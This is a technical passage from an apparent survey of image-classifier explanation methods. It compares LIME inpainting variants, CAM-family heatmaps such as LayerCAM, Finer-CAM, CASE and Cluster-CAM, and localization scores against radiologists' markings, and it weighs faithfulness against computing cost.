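|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −1.625 | – | – | – | 0.889 |
| LIME-G | −1.637 | −1.699 | −1.647 | −1.744 | 0.723 |
| LILI | −1.766 | −1.816 | −1.733 | −1.692 | 0.852 |

LILI's best result is better than LIME's by 0.19, equivalent to a rectangle about 17% smaller with the same probability. This is a modest gain on 100 images, and it came from the 3-pixel setting, the best of four tried on those same images. With 8 pixels, LIME-G did better than LILI even though its samples were much less realistic, so the quality of an explanation doesn't depend on realism alone.

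LILI's explanations agreed slightly less between runs than LIME's, as measured by Kendall's W for the top ten superpixels over ten runs. Both inpainting methods used 5 pixels here. Lindl and colleagues suggest that agreement was lower because LIME always replaces a region with the same colour, while an inpainting network's fill depends on what else is hidden. The overlap between enlarged regions may add to the variation.

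Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite, with LIME-G more consistent than LIME. Their LIME greyed regions out and drew 500 samples per run. Many greyed samples had probabilities near zero whichever regions were hidden, so the regression had little variation to fit. Mean colours keep an image more recognizable than grey does, so ordinary LIME probably had less of this problem in Lindl and colleagues' test. Whether inpainting makes LIME more or less stable therefore seems to depend on which filler it replaces.

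### Assumptions that come with the added models

DSEG-LIME, LIME-G and LILI each use a second network to explain the classifier, so the explanation depends partly on how that second network was trained. SAM divides an image into the objects people usually recognize, but the classifier may rely on a texture or on part of an object. SAM can also fail completely. It returned a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as a single region, which left LIME with nothing to compare, while SLIC still divided the photograph into usable regions.

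An inpainting network fills in hidden regions based on the images it was trained on, so it can add things that don't belong. The one in LIME-G replaced a bird with background well, but when Agarwal and Nguyen used it to fill in the background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks. LIME's random masks regularly require both kinds of replacement, and they hide about half of the image. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), which uses a text-guided image generator to turn parts of a picture into a rival class, stops at half the image because beyond that the generator often just adds another object.

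Even perfect inpainting can conceal a shortcut. Imagine a classifier whose probability for "wolf" rises from 0 to 0.9 in proportion to the amount of snow, and a photograph with ten regions of snow. If LIME replaces hidden regions with black, each snow region correctly gets a weight of 0.09. Now suppose an inpainting network fills every gap with snow as long as some snow is still visible. The probability then stays at 0.9 unless all ten regions are hidden, which happens in one mask out of 1,024. By the formula for LIME's limit, each region's weight falls to

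$$2\left(0.9-0.9\cdot\frac{1023}{1024}\right)\approx0.002.$$

The explanation would miss the snow even though the classifier uses only the snow. Inpainting has the same problem with the blue sky behind an airliner, because it would replace the sky with more blue sky.

Whether the weight of 0.002 is wrong depends on what the user wants to know. It correctly shows that one patch of snow adds almost no information when snow surrounds it. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) explains that replacing features without regard to their context can create combinations that force a model to extrapolate, whereas replacements that fit the context preserve the patterns in the data but measure something different. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". It reports that one influential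 comparison recommends being true to the model for most purposes, but objects that this ignores the setting in which people use the model. For someone checking a classifier for shortcuts, being true to the model matters more, and the low weight for snow would be misleading.

Sometimes the assumption built into the inpainting network is what the user needs. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) mentions medical studies that replace a lesion with realistic healthy tissue. The user then learns how the classifier would respond to a similar scan without the lesion.

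Filling regions with a plain colour also involves assumptions, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that some ways of removing features implicitly assume a data distribution different from the real one. Vision transformers don't need fillers, because they can process an image with some patches left out. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that hiding regions distorted a transformer's output less than a ResNet's, and that leaving patches out worked better than blacking them out. Retraining a ResNet on images with missing parts also helped, but the explanation then applies to the retrained network.

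For an existing convolutional network, a practical check is to run LIME with two fillers that fail in different ways, such as black and inpainting. Mean colour and inpainting are a poor pair because both would fill the sky with blue again. If the sky gets a high weight with black and almost none with inpainting, either the classifier relies on the sky or the black patches disturbed it. The user can test which by pasting the airliner onto a different background.

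## Comparison with image regions marked by people

Many researchers score heatmaps against boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the object in each image. This does not require hiding any part of the image, so the score does not depend on a replacement colour. But the score measures localization, and it is evidence about faithfulness only if the classifier used the marked object.

### Intersection over union and the pointing games

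Let $L$ be the heatmap, $G$ the set of pixels that a person marked, and $H$ the set of pixels where the heatmap reaches or exceeds a chosen threshold. Two common scores are

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap G|}{|H\cup G|},\qquad E=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in G}L_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard index applied to pixels. $E$ is the score of the energy-based pointing game, the share of the heatmap's total value that falls inside the marked area. The original pointing game uses only the location of the heatmap's highest value, and its hit rate is the share of images in which that point lies inside the marked area.

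Suppose a heatmap has nine cells, and a person marked the first two cells of the top row:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}8&4&0\\4&2&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The highest value, 8, lies in a marked cell, so the heatmap scores a hit in the pointing game. The marked cells hold 12 of the total 20, so $E$ is 0.6. With a threshold at half the maximum, three cells count as highlighted and two of them are marked, so the IoU is 2/3. With a threshold at a fifth of the maximum, five cells count as highlighted and the IoU falls to 0.4. Researchers can therefore change a method's IoU considerably by changing the threshold, even if the heatmaps stay the same.

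The two pointing games need no threshold, but some uninformative maps score well on them. A heatmap whose only bright pixel is on the bird gets the maximum score in both. A uniform heatmap gets an energy score equal to the marked share of the image, which is 0.4 if the bird's box fills 40% of the photograph.

### LayerCAM: finer maps from earlier layers

CAM heatmaps have low IoU when the object is small. In a ResNet, the last feature maps of a 224-pixel image have 7×7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. Software enlarges this grid by blending neighbouring cells, which smooths the heatmap but adds no information. If one cell is active and the rest are zero, about 630 pixels are above half the maximum. The IoU with a 10×10-pixel object is then at most 0.16, even if the bright spot is centred on it. With VGG-16's 14×14 grid, the limit would be about 0.63.

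Earlier layers have finer grids (28×28 and 56×56 cells in VGG-16), but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps get worse there. An early filter may respond to any vertical edge, on a bird's tail as well as on the fence behind it, and Grad-CAM gives both the same weight. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, give every cell its own weight instead. *VR-FuseNet* (2025), which applies the method to photographs of the retina, states the weight as the gradient at that cell, or zero if the gradient is negative:

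$$w^k_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right),\qquad M^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}\right).$$

With LayerCAM, an edge on the tail can get a positive weight while the same kind of edge on the fence gets none. In the earlier example with unequal gradients, LayerCAM gives 12 and 2 in the top row and zeros below. The zero in the bottom-right cell is correct because that cell lowered the score, whereas Grad-CAM gave it a 2.

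LayerCAM differs from HiResCAM only in dropping the negative gradients, but it loses HiResCAM's exactness as a result. If some features at a cell add 12 to the class score and others subtract 10, HiResCAM shows 2 for that cell and LayerCAM shows 12.

Jiang and colleagues compute such maps at several layers and merge them, so that the late layers supply the rough position and the early ones the detail. They report that the merged maps locate and outline objects better than those of earlier methods. A later comparison in *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) partly supports this. LayerCAM's energy score was 0.02 to 0.18 higher than Grad-CAM's in five of six tests on birds, cars and aircraft, and practically the same in the sixth. These tests used vision transformers, which keep the same number of patches in every layer, so the gain must come from the separate weights and not from a finer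 grid.

Eshghi and colleagues warn that high-resolution methods can amplify noise if they are only weakly tied to the class, and that a sharp map can still be unfaithful.

### Finer-CAM: explaining the difference between two classes

A bird expert explaining why a photograph shows a particular species usually points to the features that rule out similar species. An ordinary CAM map instead shows what raised the score of one class, and the same features may have raised the scores of competing classes just as much. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala. Both birds have blue bodies and differ mainly in wing colour, but Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes are almost identical and centre on the body.

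Finer-CAM explains the score of the target class $c$ minus a multiple of the score of a similar class $d$. Since gradients of a difference are differences of gradients, the weight of each feature map becomes

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k=\alpha^c_k-\gamma\,\alpha^d_k,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. It is 0 for ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.6 by default in Finer-CAM. The method needs no photograph of the second species, because the classifier's weights for that class are enough.

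A network with global average pooling might have two feature maps. The first responds to blue plumage, with a value of 4 on the body and 1 on the wing. The second responds to brown wing bars, with a value of 0 on the body and 2 on the wing. The first map has a weight of 3 for both the grosbeak and the grandala, and the second has a weight of 3 for the grosbeak and 0 for the grandala.

| Heatmap | Body | Wing |
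|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CAM, grosbeak | 12 | 9 |
| Ordinary CAM, grandala | 12 | 3 |
| Finer-CAM, grosbeak against grandala, $\gamma=0.6$ | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Finer-CAM, grosbeak against grandala, $\gamma=1$ | 0 | 6 |

The ordinary map for the grosbeak peaks on the body, which contributed equally to both class scores. With $\gamma=1$, only the wing remains, and it accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. On a network of this type, the map before the ReLU is then an exact breakdown of that difference. With the default $\gamma=0.6$, the body keeps some colour, and the map corresponds to the first score minus 60% of the second, which has no obvious meaning. Zhang and colleagues chose this value because it did well in masking tests.

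Finer-CAM subtracts the weights before applying the ReLU. Subtracting one finished heatmap from another gives noisy results, since the ReLU has already removed the negative values from both.

Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of two large pretrained transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. Finer-CAM compared each target class with its three most similar classes and averaged the results. The table gives the energy scores with CLIP before and after adding the comparison.

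| | Birds (CUB-200) | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.582 → 0.629 | 0.561 → 0.565 | 0.608 → 0.614 |
| LayerCAM | 0.625 → 0.682 | 0.581 → 0.592 | 0.662 → 0.664 |
| Score-CAM | 0.670 → 0.683 | 0.565 → 0.575 | 0.595 → 0.602 |

All nine scores rose, as did all nine with DINOv2, though many of the gains are tiny. The boxes enclose the whole bird or car, so colour on the body counts as much as colour on the wing. The scores therefore show that Finer-CAM puts less colour on the background, but not whether it found the feature that separates the species.

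Less colour on the background isn't always an improvement either. In one photograph of a bird on a beach, Grad-CAM highlighted the beach and Finer-CAM removed most of that highlighting. If the beach raised the scores of both species, it does not explain the choice between them, so removing the highlighting is correct. But a user looking for shortcuts would want to know that the classifier responds to beaches, which the contrastive map doesn't show.

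Zhang and colleagues tested the distinguishing features directly by hiding the top 5% of pixels and measuring how much more confidence the model lost in the target class than in the most similar class. Finer-CAM raised this relative drop in 29 of 30 comparisons, for example from 0.174 to 0.192 for Grad-CAM on a set of 525 bird species. Ordinary deletion scores hardly changed. The relative drop favours Finer-CAM by design, because it measures the gap between two classes and Finer-CAM highlights the features that cause that gap.

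The result also depends on the reference class. Using only the second-ranked class as the reference raised the relative drop to 0.198, the third-ranked class gave 0.178, and the fourth gave 0.174, the same as with no comparison. For a bird with a yellow neck and chest, the highlighted area moved to the wing, the head or the back as the reference species changed. All three maps may be right, since different features distinguish the bird from different species, but a reader needs to know the reference to interpret them.

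Finer-CAM helps little when no class resembles the target, and Zhang and colleagues report that it often fails when the classifier's prediction is wrong. Failing on wrong predictions is a serious limit because they are often the ones people most want to explain.

Explaining the difference between two class scores should take little extra computation. The difference is a single number, so one backward pass is enough, as in Grad-CAM. One pass is also enough for several reference classes if the software averages their scores first. With Score-CAM, each masked forward pass already produces the scores of all classes. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as efficient but give no timings.

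### CASE: removing what similar classes share

Williamson and colleagues propose the CASE method because they found that heatmaps for a network's two highest-ranked classes often overlap heavily. On ImageNet photographs, the typical overlap for Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM was clearly below one half on only one of the four networks, DenseNet-201. It was clearly below one half on two networks for LayerCAM and on three each for Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM.

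DenseNet's good result depended on the choice of layer. When Williamson and colleagues took the heatmaps from the final normalization layer instead of the last convolution, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. They conclude that the last convolution holds more selective features. However, that convolution adds only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that DenseNet-201 passes to its classifier. Its heatmaps may differ more between classes partly because they leave out most of the feature maps the classifier uses.

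CASE works in these steps:

1. From labelled validation images, find the classes that the network most often confuses with the target, three by default.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of the target's score with respect to the feature maps, and the average gradient $\bar g$ of the confused classes' scores.
3. Remove from $g$ the part that points in the same direction as $\bar g$:

$$g^\perp=g-\frac{\langle g,\bar g\rangle}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g.$$

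4. Multiply the feature maps by $g^\perp$, add them up and apply a ReLU.

In the two-bird example, the fraction in step 3 equals 1, so CASE gives the same map as Finer-CAM with $\gamma=1$. The methods differ when the gradients have different strengths. If the grandala's weight for blue were 6 instead of 3, CASE would subtract half of the grandala's gradient and again cancel the blue exactly, without the user having to choose a strength. If the target and its rivals had parallel gradients, the map would be blank, but this happened in none of the 4,774 maps that Williamson and colleagues checked.

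CASE's typical overlap was below one half on all four networks, as expected for a method that removes what similar classes share. Hiding pixels is a more informative test because it measures whether the remaining areas matter to the classifier. On ResNet-50, hiding the top 5% of pixels lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, but this difference could easily be due to chance. On VGG-19, CASE's drop of 0.132 was smaller than LayerCAM's 0.154 and Score-CAM's 0.147. According to the paper's text, Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG-19, but the paper's table lists a drop of only 0.102 for Grad-CAM++.

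These results fit the method's purpose. Features that two classes share can strongly affect the score, so a map that leaves them out should often do worse in a masking test of one class.

CASE takes more computation than Finer-CAM because it computes a separate gradient for each confused class, so it needs four backward passes by default. Two would be enough, since the average of several gradients is the gradient of the average score. Using one confused class instead of three, five or ten made little difference to the results.

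### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

The best-known medical comparison uses CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays on which radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings. Other radiologists marked the same images independently, which provides a human score for comparison. In a 2022 evaluation by the dataset's creators, Grad-CAM generally located findings better than six other heatmap methods, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes.

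Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) used the same images to compare Grad-CAM with MedicalPatchNet, a classifier that produces its own heatmap. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, runs each one separately through the same network, and averages the 64 class scores. The patch scores form the heatmap, so it shows exactly how much each patch contributed. MedicalPatchNet was about as accurate as the ordinary network of the same type that Wienholt and colleagues used for Grad-CAM. The table shows hit rates for some of the findings.

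| Finding | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.510 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.972 |
| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 0.195 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Tubes, pacemakers and other devices | 0.272 | 0.668 | 0.933 |
| Mean of all ten findings | 0.376 | 0.485 | 0.814 |

MedicalPatchNet's map is exact at the level of patches, but its highest point missed the radiologists' outline in about half of the cases. Some misses may come from the size of the patches, which are 64 pixels wide. Others probably occur because the classifier uses different parts of the image from those the radiologists marked. For an enlarged heart, people outline the whole organ, while a classifier may need only part of its edge. A low hit rate therefore doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful.

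In a study by Wienholt and colleagues, whether Grad-CAM or MedicalPatchNet had the higher IoU depended on which cases were included. On correctly detected findings, Grad-CAM scored 0.227 and MedicalPatchNet 0.164. When missed findings and false alarms were also included, Grad-CAM scored 0.052 and MedicalPatchNet 0.056. Any highlighted area in a false alarm has an IoU of zero, so the second pair of scores depends partly on how often each classifier was wrong.

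More recent results on Grad-CAM vary widely. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the hit rate is the share of findings for which the map's peak fell inside the reference outline. On 520 findings, it was 57.5% with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. With the same DenseNet, the hit rate over all annotated findings was 54.1% on X-rays from Stanford and 32.7% on X-rays from Vietnam. It reached 96.4% for enlarged hearts in images from the hospital that supplied the internal test set, but the heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a map that always peaked there would also do well.

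*DD-CAM* (2026) describes a method that looks for the smallest set of feature maps that preserves the classifier's decision. On ChestX-ray14, another collection of chest X-rays, the method's IoU with radiologists' markings was 0.263, which is 4.4 times Grad-CAM's (about 0.06). It covered 69% of the marked area on average, but only 31% of what it highlighted was inside that area, so its highlighted regions were roughly twice as large as the findings.

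By contrast, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a hit rate of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 scans. The few failures mostly involved nodules that were smaller than 3 mm or had low contrast. Grad-CAM's formula is the same in all these studies, so the differences in results must come from the classifiers, the images, the size of the findings and the scoring rules. A result from one hospital or one type of scan is therefore weak evidence of how well Grad-CAM will work on another.

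Some researchers without outlines use a much weaker test. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) measures the share of Grad-CAM's strongest highlighting that falls inside a region for the lungs that is the same for every patient, so a heatmap would pass even if it highlighted the wrong lung.

### When a closer match means a worse explanation

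Wienholt and colleagues illustrate the central problem with an imaginary dataset in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the marker "R" and every X-ray without one carries "L". A network learns to read the markers. One explanation method correctly highlights the marker, while another highlights bones at random. A comparison with radiologists' outlines ranks the random method higher, because that method sometimes highlights a fracture by chance and the correct one never does.

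For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, a segmentation network such as SAM could outline the wolf without running the classifier and still get a higher IoU than every CAM method.

Classifiers of real X-rays rely on shortcuts too. In one image that the classifiers wrongly labelled as pneumothorax, all four heatmap methods tested by Wienholt and colleagues highlighted a chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to treat pneumothorax, so the tube predicts the label even though it isn't part of the disease. These heatmaps would score zero against an outline of diseased tissue, although they revealed why the prediction was wrong.

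*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) measured both properties. The researchers covered each cell of a 16×16 grid with the image's mean value, recorded the change in the class score, and compared the resulting map with each heatmap. For Grad-CAM the rank correlation was weak, at 0.170 with a ResNet-50 and 0.209 with a DenseNet-121. They conclude that the map from PACE, the paper's localization method, shows where a finding is but does not explain the classifier. They advise using PACE to find the region and a class activation map to learn why the model made its prediction. They recommend PACE for finding the region only to users who can accept an IoU of 0.1 to 0.25, and a box ten times as large as the finding can reach 0.1.

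In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of an explanation. It has "causal validity" if changing the highlighted tissue changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps a pathologist reach a medically meaningful understanding. A heatmap that marks the edge of a slide may be causally valid but useless to a pathologist. They argue that clinical trust requires both properties, so agreement with a pathologist can't replace a test on the model.

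Human markings can still help test faithfulness if other evidence shows that the classifier used the marked region, as in the experiments with planted watermarks. They can also help test the classifier. If the classifier's heatmap is exact, as MedicalPatchNet's is for patches, highlighting far from the disease points to a problem with the classifier, not the explanation.

Localization is the right test when someone wants to know where the object is. Researchers use CAM maps to train segmentation networks without hand-drawn outlines, and for that purpose it doesn't matter why a map highlights the right place. Progress on localization has been slower than many papers suggest. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* compared five newer methods with the original CAM under one protocol, which allowed location labels only for a small separate set of images, and found no major improvement.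 Networks trained directly on those few labelled images outperformed all six methods.

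## Measured computing cost and ways to reduce it

CAM needs one forward pass, and Grad-CAM adds part of a backward pass. Score-CAM needs a forward pass for every feature map, and LIME needs 1,000 forward passes with its default settings. These counts are the best starting point for comparing methods because they don't depend on the computer used. But users notice the running time, and published running times differ far more than the counts can explain.

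### From passes to seconds

A GPU, the processor that usually runs neural networks, can work on many images at once. A single image leaves most of it idle, so processing images in batches takes less time per image. Suppose a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds for one image and 150 milliseconds for a batch of 50, which is 3 milliseconds per image. Suppose also Grad-CAM's partial backward pass takes 2 milliseconds.

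| Method | Passes | Seconds, one image at a time | Seconds, batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1 forward | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Score-CAM on VGG-16 | 512 forward | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| LIME | 1,000 forward | 10 | 3 |
| Score-CAM on ResNet-50 | 2,048 forward | 20 | 6.1 |

Batching makes LIME more than three times as fast here without changing its result. It doesn't speed up CAM on a single photograph, but when there are thousands of photographs to explain, they can be batched for CAM too, and LIME then again takes about 1,000 times as long as CAM.

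Some passes also need much less computation than others. Ablation-CAM changes the feature maps after the last convolution, so only the layers that follow have to run again. In VGG-16, these layers account for about 124 million of the network's 15.5 billion multiplications, so all 512 ablations together need about as much arithmetic as four full passes. Published timings don't show this reduction. In *Cluster-CAM*, Feng, Ji and colleagues (2024) measured 2.2 seconds for Ablation-CAM and 4.6 seconds for Score-CAM with VGG-16 on an RTX 3070 graphics card. Their software probably reran most of the network for each ablation.

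Papers count passes through the network differently. For Ablation-CAM on VGG-16, Feng and colleagues list 256 forward passes and Ntrougkas and colleagues list 2,048, although the last convolutional layer has 512 feature maps. Both papers list Grad-CAM at one forward pass and leave out its backward pass.

### Grouping the feature maps

Neighbouring filters often respond to similar things, so testing every feature map separately repeats a lot of work. Eshghi and colleagues describe Ablation-CAM++, which groups the maps recursively and removes groups instead of single maps. This saves time when the maps in a group act alike. But if two of them push the class score in opposite directions, removing both may leave the score unchanged, and the whole group will look unimportant.

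Cluster-CAM applies grouping to Score-CAM's masking:

1. Run the image through the network and sort the last feature maps into a few clusters of similar maps, typically six.
2. Average the maps in each cluster, enlarge each average to the size of the image, and multiply the image by it.
3. Run each masked image through the network and record the score for the class.
4. Take the average map with the highest score and subtract a share of the one with the lowest.

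The table shows Feng and colleagues' results for VGG-16. The last column gives the percentage of images where a box drawn from the heatmap overlapped the object's box with an IoU above 50%.

| | Seconds | Forward passes listed | Average Drop (low is good) | Increase in Confidence (high is good) | Correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.078 | 1 | 17.9 | 19.2 | 59.4 |
| Ablation-CAM | 2.206 | 256 | 12.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 |
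| Score-CAM | 4.647 | 256 | 12.2 | 25.5 | 61.8 |
| Cluster-CAM | 0.382 | 6 | 11.6 | 26.1 | 61.2 |

Cluster-CAM uses 43 times fewer passes than are listed for Score-CAM, but it is only 12 times as fast. Clustering takes about a third of its time, and each additional cluster adds roughly 0.035 seconds.

Cluster-CAM's masking scores are slightly better than Score-CAM's, so the saving in computation doesn't seem to make its explanations worse. But Average Drop favours both methods because they choose maps that do well as masks. Deletion and insertion are less circular tests, and Cluster-CAM also had the best results on those.

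The subtraction in step 4 is harder to justify. If the six masked images get probabilities between 0.3 and 0.8, every cluster preserves some evidence for the class. But Cluster-CAM ignores the middle four clusters and subtracts the lowest-scoring one as evidence against the class. In a photograph of a guenon, a type of monkey, this removed the face and left only the forehead highlighted. Feng and colleagues argue that the dark face misleads the network because langurs, which are also monkeys, have black faces. That may be true, but a low score when only the face is visible doesn't prove it. A better test would be to hide the face and see whether the guenon score rises.

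The method also needs tuning, because the heatmap changes with the number of clusters and the best number differs between networks and between images. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that users have to adjust the settings carefully for different objects. Trying several settings on each image would use up part of the time saved.

### Testing positions, or only some of the maps

Recipro-CAM masks positions in the grid instead of whole feature maps. ResNet-50 has 2,048 final feature maps but only 49 positions, so the method needs far fewer tests, and each one runs only the layers after the feature maps. Recipro-CAM's developers report that it is about 148 times as fast as Score-CAM. Eshghi and colleagues note that it still scores well on ADCC, the combined measure that penalizes large heatmaps.

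On a network with global average pooling, removing one position from the last feature maps lowers the class score by exactly that position's share of the CAM map. Testing all 49 positions therefore only reproduces what CAM computes directly with less computation. Testing positions is more useful on networks with several layers after the last convolution, where CAM is not available and Grad-CAM is not guaranteed to be accurate.

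gScoreCAM keeps Score-CAM's masking but applies it to fewer feature maps. It computes gradients once, selects the maps with the highest values, and runs masked images only for those. Eshghi and colleagues report that this is about eight times as fast as Score-CAM on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and still locates objects well. The cost is that gScoreCAM depends on gradients again, which Score-CAM was designed to avoid. In the earlier example of a cat with two visible ears, the gradients of both ear features are zero, so gScoreCAM might never test them.

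### Training an explainer in advance

Another approach does most of the work once for each classifier. Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022), in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, introduced L-CAM, which learns a weight for every pair of feature map and class. Its heatmap is

$$L^c=\sum_k w^c_kA^k+b^c.$$

This is the original CAM formula plus a constant, which disappears when the software rescales the heatmap. The weights come from a separate round of training that leaves the classifier unchanged. In the more accurate version, the software multiplies each training image by its heatmap, runs the result through the classifier, and adjusts the weights so that the classifier still makes its original prediction. Two further terms in the training objective favor small, smooth heatmaps.

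Once trained, L-CAM needs one forward pass per explanation, but the training takes a lot of computation. Gkartzonika and colleagues went through ImageNet's 1.3 million training images 7 times for VGG-16 and 25 times for ResNet-50. Each time, every image needs a forward pass for the original, another for the masked version, and a backward pass. Counting all three equally gives about 27 million passes for VGG-16 and 98 million for ResNet-50. Compared with Score-CAM, L-CAM starts to save computing time after roughly 50,000 explanations on either network. It saves hardly any compared with Grad-CAM, which needs only slightly more computation per explanation and no training.

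T-TAME, by Ntrougkas and colleagues, extends the idea to several layers and to vision transformers. It takes feature maps from three layers, processes each set with a small trainable layer, enlarges the results to match the finest of the three grids, and combines them into one heatmap per class. For ResNet-50, the heatmaps have 28×28 cells instead of 7×7. However, its design implies that the explainer for ResNet-50 has about 9 million weights, compared with about 26 million in ResNet-50 itself.

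Both explainers learn to produce masks that preserve the prediction, and Average Drop measures how well a mask does this. Ntrougkas and colleagues point out that without the terms for size and smoothness, the easiest solution would be to mask nothing. This would be almost the same as Fake-CAM, which has a nearly perfect Average Drop but explains nothing.

ROAD is a better test here because it is less similar to the training objective. Ntrougkas and colleagues report the average confidence that remains when the most important pixels are removed first, and again when the least important are removed first. The table shows the second value minus the first, in percentage points, so higher is better.

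| | Forward passes on VGG-16 / ResNet-50 / transformer | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 / 1 / 1 | 49.8 | 54.4 | 49.2 |
| Score-CAM | 512 / 2,048 / 768 | 50.9 | 49.8 | 33.0 |
| RISE | 4,000 / 8,000 / 8,000 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 44.0 |
| L-CAM | 1 / 1 / – | 51.4 | 52.1 | – |
| T-TAME | 1 / 1 / 1 | 55.8 | 49.5 | 55.1 |

T-TAME did best on VGG-16 and the transformer, beating even RISE, which uses thousands of random masks. On ResNet-50 it did worst of these five methods, although it had the best Average Drop. Ntrougkas and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50's coarse feature maps, which they think make the ranking of unimportant pixels noisy. But Grad-CAM uses only the coarsest of those maps and scored five points higher. A more likely reason is that Grad-CAM's weights on ResNet-50 are the ones the network itself uses, whereas T-TAME replaces them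 with weights learned for a different purpose. Training an explainer to save time is therefore unnecessary on ResNet-50.

A trained explainer also works only for the classifier it was trained on, so anyone who updates the classifier has to retrain the explainer, with access to suitable images. To check that T-TAME's heatmaps depend on the classifier, Ntrougkas and colleagues replaced a transformer's weights with random numbers, and the heatmap for their example image changed drastically. This is weaker evidence than it would be for Grad-CAM, because T-TAME's explainer was not trained on feature maps from a random network. Its output would probably have changed whether or not it explained the original classifier faithfully.

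### Fewer or cheaper samples for LIME

The simplest way to speed up LIME is to draw fewer samples, but this increases random error. By the earlier formula for the standard error, going from 1,000 samples to 500 with 72 regions raises the error of each weight by nearly half. The explanations may lose less of their usefulness. In experiments by Pihlgren and Främling with about 49 regions, explanations from 400 masks scored almost as well as those from 4,000 or more, but those from 50 scored far worse. Going below a few hundred samples therefore seems unwise, and an image with more regions would need more samples.

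Choosing samples better can also reduce computation. GLIME, stratified sampling and BayLIME all aim to get more from each forward pass. MPS-LIME, short for "modified perturbed sampling", uses the connections between superpixels to choose which ones to show together. *A Novel Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model in Image Classification problem* (Cao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes its running time on an Inception network as nearly half of LIME's. Because MPS-LIME chooses masks differently, it also converges to different values than LIME does.

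Reducing the number of classifier passes does not always reduce LIME's running time in proportion, because LIME also does work outside the classifier. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues timed several methods on a Titan X graphics card in *SWAG*. RISE took 17.5 seconds for 8,000 passes on ResNet-50, or 2.2 milliseconds per pass. At that rate LIME's 1,000 passes would take 2.2 seconds, but LIME took 4.8. The same calculation for VGG-16 gives 3.3 seconds for the passes, against 5.8 measured. The remaining time, about 2.5 seconds in both cases, presumably went to dividing the image into superpixels, making the masked copies and fitting the surrogate model. Halving the number of samples on ResNet-50 would then save between about a quarter and half of the total time, depending on how much of this other work shrinks with it.

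Filling hidden regions with better replacement content makes LIME slower. In tests by Lindl and colleagues, LIME took 4.4 seconds per image when it used mean colours. LIME-G, which uses an older inpainting network, took about 9 seconds. LILI, which uses a newer one, took 12 to 13 seconds, so its inpainting takes longer than the rest of LIME combined.

### SeCAM: a CAM map averaged over superpixels

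Cao and colleagues try to avoid LIME's sampling altogether. They like the form of LIME's explanations, which show whole patches of the photograph, and find CAM's heatmaps too broad. Their method, Segmentation – Class Activation Mapping (SeCAM), computes a CAM map and displays it in LIME's form:

1. Compute the heatmap $M^c$ from the last feature maps. If the network has global average pooling and one layer of weights, use the ordinary CAM weights. Otherwise, multiply each value in the feature maps by its own gradient and add up the products over all maps.
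2. Divide the image into superpixels with SLIC.
3. Give each superpixel $s$ the average of the heatmap over its $|s|$ pixels:

$$M^c_s=\frac1{|s|}\sum_{(x,y)\in s}M^c(x,y).$$

4. Show the superpixels with the highest averages. The user chooses either how many to show or a threshold, such as 60% or 80% of the highest average.

The gradient version of step 1 computes the same product as HiResCAM, so it is not guaranteed to be exact for VGG-16, one of the three networks that Cao and colleagues tested.

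The average in step 3 is meant to keep large superpixels from having an advantage over small ones, but it gives small ones an advantage.

| Superpixel | Pixels | Average of the heatmap | Sum of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 200 | 9 | 1,800 |
| Head | 600 | 7 | 4,200 |
| Body | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 |

If the user asks for two regions, SeCAM shows the beak and the head. But in a network with global average pooling, a region's contribution to the class score is proportional to the sum of its CAM values, and in this example the body accounts for two thirds of the total. LIME's weights also behave like sums, at least for linear classifiers. SeCAM and LIME therefore rank regions by different quantities, even though their pictures look alike.

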